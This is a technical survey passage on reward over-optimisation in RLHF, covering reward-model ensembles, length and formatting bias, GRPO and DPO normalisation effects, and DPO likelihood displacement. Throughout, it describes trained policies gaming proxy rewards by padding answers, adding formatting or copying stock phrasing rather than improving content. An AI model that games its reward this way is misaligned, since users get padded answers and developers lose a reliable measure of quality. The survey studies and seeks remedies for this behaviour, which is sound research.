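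Their method instead penalises tokens that the reward model's training data does not support. With this penalty, the gold score rose throughout training for all three proxy sizes, even at KL distances where the ordinary penalty had already failed. But the method assumes that the reward model is accurate on answers like those in its training data, so it would not penalise a habit that is both common and overrated in the preference data.

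Ensembles average the scores of several reward models, or take the lowest, so that an answer cannot succeed by fooling just one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much this depends on the models making different mistakes. If $J$ models have errors of equal size with average correlation ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

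independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7, and no number of models is worth more than two. Disagreement between the models is a poor warning sign as well, since an error that all of them share produces none. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the models' scores alone without further assumptions; it takes some outside measure of quality. Earlier experiments, which they review, fit this picture. Ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members already differed before reward-model training, but common faults survived.

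A more targeted approach is to correct the reward for a known habit. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents the habit from becoming more common on a given prompt. It subtracts

$$\lambda=\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the score of every answer with the habit, whenever that number is positive. In the simple example, λ is exactly the unearned advantage δ. The correction requires a detector for the habit that stays reliable while the policy trains against it, and the detector is itself a measure that has become a target. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

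More preference data allow harder optimisation, though with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A smaller one wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Taken literally, doubling the improvement would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. The measured peaks, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the square-root-of-logarithm curve well, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the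 smallest proxy. The experiments selected and reweighted existing samples, so the rule still awaits a test in actual policy training.

The result also depends on which answers the raters compare. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic collected new comparisons of its latest policies' answers roughly every week and trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged data. In a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data included such answers. New comparisons address the cause of the extremal problem by training the reward model on answers that have become common during training, but they do not correct the raters' preferences. If raters favour a habit, collecting more of their choices gives a more precise estimate of that preference, and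 the policy still learns the habit.

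## Why do reward models and raters push assistants towards long answers?

Raters choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than chance. A reward model trained on their choices produces scores that correlate with length much more strongly than the choices themselves do. Training the policy on those scores can then increase reward mostly by making answers longer.

### From rater to policy

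In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the growth in answer length through each stage of training. Researchers had long noticed this growth but mostly dismissed it as a quirk of PPO. The study used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. In WebGPT, human raters compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one unhelpful.

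| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

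The human raters in WebGPT had the weakest preference for length, yet the scores of the reward model trained on their choices correlated most strongly with it. Singhal and colleagues examined the reward models' training and found that, on most pairs, the predicted margin between the two answers stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from those pairs. The pairs they ranked confidently were mostly those in which the longer answer had won. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length is easy to learn, and the WebGPT reward model learned little else. It predicted held-out choices with 61.5% accuracy, against 55.7% for picking the longer answer.

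Optimisation then magnifies the preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55.7% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of 0.23 points. Singhal and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.04. If answers were either long or short and only length affected the score, the optimal policy at that β would multiply the odds of a long answer by about 300.

The researchers estimated how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into bins of 20 tokens and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose among answers of similar length. This estimate is rough because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. But even in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, only an estimated 15% of the gain came from anything other than length. The non-length share was higher on Stack, partly because its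 answers were already near the length limit.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer came to a target length. This reproduced nearly all of the improvement over SFT, as the last two rows of the table show. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour length, but length alone did not determine their choices. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference by discouraging repetitive filler, so that the easiest way to lengthen an answer was to make it more descriptive.

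Two further experiments suggest that answers get longer because of the preference data and what a model learns from them. When the researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons instead, its scores fell with length and PPO did not make answers longer, so whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. DPO, which has no separate reward model, lengthened answers in all three settings, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. However, the loss formulas of GRPO and DPO also have their own effects on length.

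Answers still grow longer during training with better reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with standard GRPO and a leading open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The trained model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of demanding user requests, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

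### Useful length and padding

Some of the extra length is useful. When given a WebGPT question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the model answered only "paper cups and plastic cups" before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and went through the other options. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes explicitly ask for them. An explanation with evidence is usually better than a vague sentence, and it takes more words, so a reward that was entirely independent of length would miss some of what makes an answer complete.

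Another WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model's answer was several times longer but explained less. It added discomfort, safety concerns, personal choice and medical conditions, then concluded that the matter was mostly one of "choice and comfort".

The average length of a policy's answers cannot distinguish these two cases. Researchers have several ways to do so:

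- Compare answers of equal length. If training improved their content, the newer ones should still score higher, which is the idea behind Singhal's bins.
- Hold the content fixed and change the length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model pad them to 477. Whatever a reward model adds for the padded version, it is not adding for correctness. An older reward model based on DeBERTa could not tell right from wrong at ordinary lengths, but often picked the right answer once somebody had padded it.
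- Look at cases where people chose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects these from a public set of 140,000 human comparisons. In each, the rejected answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and has at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will rank these pairs wrongly.
- Shorten the policy's answers by training and see whether quality falls.

Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by removing pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and the results differed by task. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons, so most of the length that PPO had added there was evidently padding. On RLCD, the balanced data also led to shorter answers, but they won only 44% of comparisons.

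### Headings, lists and stock phrases

Formatting can spread in the same way as length. A list may make a complicated answer easier to follow, so raters have some reason to prefer one, and a reward model can learn to reward the list itself. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", as biases alongside length. Each is easy to count, and a policy can produce any of them without knowing more about the subject. Bold text adds only a few characters, so a length penalty would hardly discourage it.

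Familiar phrasing is harder to measure than length. For each of 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues measured how typical it was of each of ten language models relative to the others, then correlated these measurements with scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. They suggest that reward models learn the style of the language models that wrote their training data. If so, a policy could raise its score by adopting another model's phrasing.

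The same tests apply to formatting as to length. A numbered list helps a reader who has to carry out steps in order. But a reward model is scoring layout if it gives the same two sentences a higher score when they appear as bullets under a heading.

### Debiased reward models

The most direct remedy is to change what the reward model learns. The simplest way is to balance the preference data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often, but this failed on two of Singhal's three datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model still favoured longer answers.

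Zhao and colleagues instead train a small second network to predict the reward from length alone, then train the reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with that prediction. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping. A fixed penalty per token fits this curve badly because it subtracts too little among short answers and too much among long ones.

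In their test data, drawn from Anthropic's comparisons, the longer answer won 58% of the time. An ordinary reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B was right on 81% of the pairs where the longer answer won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter answer won. The correction lowered the first figure to 74% and raised the second to 66%, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged at about 70%. The researchers also used each reward model to relabel pairs for DPO. Training on the corrected model's labels produced answers of 174 tokens instead of 254, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, reached 58.9% with answers of 244 tokens.

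Such corrections can go too far. In Fein's mathematics test, several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, penalised the padded solutions and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was one of these models, yet Li's policy doubled its answer length on chat prompts when using it as the reward model. A reward model can thus penalise length on one kind of prompt and encourage it on another.

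Averages over many prompts can hide length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a published correction that estimates the effect of length by pooling answers to all prompts. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The pooled figure was misleading because training depends on comparisons within a prompt. Fein and colleagues had more success by removing the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates padded from concise answers. This reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, and best-of-64 selection with the corrected scores improved length-adjusted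 win rates for four of five reward models.

### Length penalties, instructions and rescaling

Developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward model's score without changing the model itself. This worked poorly in Singhal's experiments. On WebGPT and Stack, PPO with the penalty failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD, the answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

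A length penalty can also make a model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. Average length fell from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 with the strongest one. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither. The researchers think this happens because the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. They also surveyed 30 published remedies for reward bias and found none with enough reported information to rule out such a side effect.

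A user can also ask for a short answer, and a developer can train the model to comply by rewarding it for hitting the requested length. L1, a method for reasoning models, subtracts the gap between the actual and target lengths from the reward. But someone must know the right length in advance, and fixed limits do badly when problems differ in difficulty. In Li's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with a limit of 4,000 tokens gave 32.5% on a hard mathematics competition, against 41.0% for GRPO without a limit. Users who don't specify a length still get whatever default the model learned from the reward.

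Li's own method, group-relative reward rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and α is the strength of the effect. Comparing each answer with others to the same prompt allows long answers where the question needs them.

A bad answer can gain more by being short when a length penalty is subtracted from its reward than when the reward is multiplied by a factor that shrinks with length. Suppose one answer has average length and earns 0.5, and another is a tenth as long and earns 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 for each average length leaves 0.20 for the better answer and 0.27 for the worse, so training favours the worse one. Rescaling with α = 0.33 gives 0.38 and 0.29, so the better answer still scores higher. Under rescaling, an answer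 that earns nothing gains nothing by being shorter. In Li's experiments, subtraction lowered the task reward at every penalty weight tried, while rescaling kept it rising. Rescaling needs rewards that are never negative, because it shrinks the rewards of long answers most, and shrinking a negative reward raises it. Li's chat runs meet this condition because the researchers convert the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1, which they did to make training more stable.

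| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

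Most of the 8B model's gain on Arena-Hard-Auto came from GRPO itself, which reached 90.6 without rescaling. Rescaling scored slightly higher with half the tokens, so judged by this score, the extra tokens added nothing. Li and colleagues did not adjust the Arena-Hard-Auto scores for length, which makes the result more convincing, because a judge biased towards long answers would have favoured standard GRPO. On the 4B model, standard GRPO greatly raised the unadjusted score but lowered the length-adjusted one.

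The chat runs used a very small α (0.00133). An answer of twice the average length lost only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains how such a small penalty could work. Once most answers score close to 1, their rewards hardly differ, and length accounts for much of the remaining difference, which the division enlarges.

### When GRPO collapses

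The same division by the standard deviation can make a length penalty dangerous. If four correct answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and each earns a reward of 1 minus a small penalty per token, GRPO's advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the penalty. *LEAD* (2026) points out that the developer's chosen penalty weight cancels in this way whenever all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages shrink with the penalty. At 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the shortest answer's advantage is 0.002.

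Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, compared reinforcement-learning algorithms by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a reward that penalised correct answers for length and repeated self-checking. RLOO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.8 points and cut length by 53%. GRPO lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and cut length by 65%.

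Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported much larger drops in accuracy in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, starting from 88.8% accuracy and 5,553 tokens per answer. Three runs, whose reward combined a bonus for short correct answers with a length term for wrong ones, ended between 62% and 66% accuracy, with answers of about 900 to 1,450 tokens. With only the bonus, one run ended at 84.4% and another at 59.6%.

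Lee and colleagues blame the collapses on the length term applied to wrong answers, but their evidence is thin. The difference between three collapses in three runs and one in two could easily be chance. The formula printed for these runs also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while the analysis assumes the opposite. In a group of $G$ answers, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, so the advantages cannot grow without limit, as the paper suggests they can. The problem is that the push towards brevity stays at full strength even when the answers differ by only a few tokens.

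Their remedy limits the bonus to correct answers, adjusts the length budget as answers get shorter, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It cut tokens by 62% on the MATH-500 benchmark while keeping accuracy close to the starting model's. Li and colleagues also avoided collapse under GRPO by rescaling rewards and discarding groups in which every answer earned the maximum.

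## How do the loss functions of GRPO and DPO change answer length?

The loss function can make answers longer or shorter during training even when the reward ignores length, as it does when a checker returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, each token's weight in the update depends on the number of tokens in the answer. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can change the loss more than a short one.

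### Dividing by the answer's length

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and then averages the loss over the answer's tokens. Leaving clipping aside, each token in answer $i$ therefore has a weight in the update proportional to $A_i/|y_i|$. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer only a tenth as strongly per token. If both answers were right and had an advantage of +1, training would reinforce the short answer ten times as strongly per token.

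Without the division, every token would have a weight of −1 or +1, and the long answer would contribute ten times as many terms to the update. This matches the theory, because the policy gradient uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified the division as a bias towards shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

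The bias need not change the average length at first. Suppose half of the answers to a problem are short and half are long, and both kinds are correct equally often. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so the increases and decreases in probability cancel on average at each length. But short correct answers gain more probability than long correct ones, and short wrong answers lose more than long wrong ones. Correct answers therefore get shorter on average and wrong answers get longer, even though the reward does not depend on length.

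DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, and its answers grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the length term may account for part of the growth. They also inspected five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide by answer length. They suspect programmers carried this over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every training sequence has the same length.

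### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's second normalisation changes how much the model learns from each problem. If one of eight answers is right, the right one has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Without division by the standard deviation, these would be 0.875 and −0.125. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what the division does to the size of the update. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, the standard deviation is

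$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

If every answer has equal weight regardless of length, GRPO's update for a problem is σ, the standard deviation of the answers' rewards, times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. Without GRPO's division by σ, the multiplier is σ² instead. With one right answer in eight, σ is 0.33, and with four it is 0.5. The harder problem therefore gets 66% of the evenly split problem's multiplier under GRPO, but only 44% without the division.

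In large groups, the division also changes what training maximises. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a problem. Subtracting the mean alone gives an average update along $\nabla p$, so training climbs the success rate itself. Dividing by the standard deviation, which approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A small gain in the success rate $p$ raises this objective by about 2 times the gain at $p=0.5$ and about 4.6 times at $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$. GRPO thus gives very easy and very hard problems more weight than the plain success rate would, but they do not necessarily dominate training. In a simple model with one parameter per problem, the step is still largest when half the answers are right,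 because $\nabla p$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, where each problem had its own single parameter, the difference was much smaller, at 17.0% against 14.3%. In small groups, attempts at very hard or very easy problems often all fail or all succeed. For example, eight attempts at a problem with a 5% success rate have a 66% chance of all failing.

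When the reward is 1 or 0, the standard deviation has no direct connection to length. It can still affect length through the choice of problems, since hard problems tend to get longer answers. It affects length directly when the reward includes a length penalty.

### Removing the divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Dr. GRPO, that removes both. It divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, and uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage. This advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

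They compared the two methods by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's answers kept growing. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its reasoning performance did not drop. The early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that some of the extra length helped the model earn reward. In their survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier.

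*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but changes the length term. It adds up the loss over all tokens in a group and divides by their total number, so a token's weight becomes

$$\frac{A_i}{\sum_{j}|y_j|}.$$

A group might have two right and two wrong answers, with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000 in each pair. Every token then has a weight of 1/2,200, positive if its answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The developers had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which the per-answer average barely discouraged.

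DAPO raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 50 points, but little of this gain came from the token average. When the developers added their changes one at a time, the token average raised the score from 41 to 42. They value it mainly for steadier training and a healthier growth in length. The last change, dynamic sampling, raised the score from 42 to 50. It discards problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. Because the changes were added in a fixed order, these figures do not measure what each would have achieved alone.

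### How large is GRPO's length bias?

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the length bias minor in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers to an update roughly balance. They found a larger effect in group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token, and clips whole answers at once. In their settings, the lower clipping limit, which applies to wrong answers, was tighter than the upper one, so more wrong answers than right ones dropped out of the update. The right answers then dominated, and among them the length term favours short ones.

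When researchers trained a vision-language model and varied only the loss, its answers grew longer under GRPO and collapsed to short ones under GSPO. Length also depended on the training data. After the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more reasoning, answers grew longer under GSPO too.

Their repair, length-unbiased sequence policy optimisation (LUSPO), multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division.

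| | Mean tokens, GSPO | Mean tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Cancelling the same factor lengthened answers here but shortened wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiment. The direction of the change depends on whether right or wrong answers influence the update more.

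In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared GRPO's per-answer average with DAPO's token average on two small models and found that the size of the bias also depends on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the per-answer average made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, training was stable.

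The researchers trace the difference to how much answers to the same prompt varied in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length was 110% of the mean for the first model and 45% for the second. Dividing by length barely changes the relative weights of a group's answers if they all have between 900 and 1,100 tokens, but it changes the relative weights of a 100-token and a 1,000-token answer tenfold. This largely reconciles the two views. A developer who starts from a model with answers of fairly uniform length may see little of the bias.

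Removing the bias does not by itself produce answers of a good length either. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the token average and no length penalty, and it wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and scored 19.5%. The best run with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer.

### Learning only from the shorter answers

Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) report the same problem with a larger model in *Sample More to Think Less*. Answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps of GRPO, although the training used the token average and the reward penalised long correct answers. They suspect that the token average discourages long wrong answers more but also encourages long right ones more, and that a model already trained on long worked solutions produces many of the latter.

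Group filtered policy optimisation (GFPO) samples a larger group of answers, keeps only the shortest and sets the advantage of the rest to zero. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the kept answers alone. Another version keeps the answers with the most reward per token.

On five benchmarks, keeping the shortest answers removed between 46% and 71% of the length that GRPO had added to the starting model's answers, and selecting by reward per token removed between 71% and 85%, with accuracy maintained. The savings in total length are smaller. On AIME 2025, GRPO had raised the average answer length from 10,900 to 14,800 tokens, so removing 46% of the increase saves about 1,800 tokens, or 12% of the answer.

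Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce the effect. They sampled 16 answers per problem and trained two small models on the eight shortest. Both models ended up giving longer answers than they did without filtering. Nohara and colleagues explain that filtering removes the long wrong answers before the model can learn to avoid them. Unlike the Microsoft runs, their experiments used no length penalty, so filtering may need a reward that already penalises length.

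### Why DPO can lengthen answers

DPO has no division by length. Its implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, β is 0.1, and training has made every token in both answers 1% more likely. The chosen answer's implicit reward is then 0.2 higher than the rejected one's, only because it has 200 more tokens. If the lengths were swapped, it would be 0.2 lower. When chosen answers tend to be longer, training can therefore lower the loss by making long text more likely in general.

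Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO made answers much longer even though the chosen answers in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, where chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and on Reddit summaries, where the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made the answers even longer.

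DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on the policy's own answers. The longer answers therefore do not simply reflect a preference for length copied from the pairs. The pattern resembles over-optimisation against a separate reward model.

Park and colleagues' remedy starts from the usual objective and subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward. Repeating DPO's derivation then gives

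$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log w_\theta(x,y_c)-\beta\log w_\theta(x,y_r)+\alpha\big(|y_c|-|y_r|\big)\Big).$$

If the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. With α at 0.01, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

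The penalty brought lengths close to those of the SFT model, with no significant change in win rates. GPT-4 was the judge and tends to prefer long answers, so these win rates understate the quality of the shorter answers. A larger β made ordinary DPO models write equally short answers, but the regularised models' win rates were nearly 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. Restraining length directly therefore reduced quality less than keeping the whole policy near the reference model.

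### SimPO's average log-probability

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as its reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\beta\cdot\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here β only sets the scale, since there is no KL penalty to weight. The loss has DPO's form with an added constant γ, which sets the margin by which the chosen answer should lead the rejected one.

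Division by length is a source of bias in GRPO, but SimPO uses it to keep long answers from getting lower rewards simply because they have more tokens. If each token has a probability of 50%, an answer's total log-probability is −69 at 100 tokens and −139 at 200. If the reward were this total, a longer chosen answer would start with a much lower reward than a shorter rejected one, and training would have to inflate the probability of long text to make up the difference. DPO avoids this problem because it compares each answer with the reference model, so both implicit rewards start at zero.

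Meng and colleagues tested the methods on four starting models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions.

| | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| Length-regularised DPO | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
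| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% | not tested | not tested |

Without the division, SimPO's models wrote long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. Park and colleagues' penalty made little difference in these tests, perhaps because ordinary DPO had less of a length problem to correct. On the Llama 3 instruct model, DPO shortened the average answer by 3% and SimPO shortened it by 4%. For that experiment, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst to form a pair. DPO's reward was a sum over tokens there too, so the sum lengthens answers only if the data also contributes.

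## What else goes wrong when DPO fits preferences directly?

DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen answers less likely. For each preference pair, the loss depends on the policy only through the gap

$$\rho=\log w_\theta(x,y_c)-\log w_\theta(x,y_r),$$

where $w_\theta$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers 40% each and all other answers 20%. A policy that gives the pair 60% and 3% has the same loss as one that gives them 20% and 1%, because the chosen answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one in both cases. Under the second policy, the other answers have gone from 20% to 79%, and the pair contains no judgement of any of them.

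The DPO gradient pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal weight. Because both depend on the same parameters, the push against the rejected answer also affects the chosen one. When the two answers are similar, this effect can outweigh the upward push and make the chosen answer less likely.

A toy model with three possible answers shows how the lost probability can move to an answer outside the preference pair. Each answer's score is a fixed starting value plus a coefficient times $h$, an internal quantity that training adjusts. The coefficient is 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". At $h=0$ the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, DPO lowers $h$, because this lowers the score of "Never" more than that of "No". At $h=-2$, "No" has fallen to 10% and "Never" to 2%, while "Yes"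 has risen to 88%. The DPO loss has still fallen, because "No" is now 5.4 times as likely as "Never" instead of twice as likely.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss decreases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

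Real models behave much like the toy model. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked for a one-token reply saying whether they agreed with it. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference trained | Preferred token | Words with a different meaning that gained |
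|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | None; variants of "yes" gained |

Displacement occurred here even with one prompt and one-token answers, and in models that had not gone through SFT. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, many training examples or long answers, or the preceding SFT stage.

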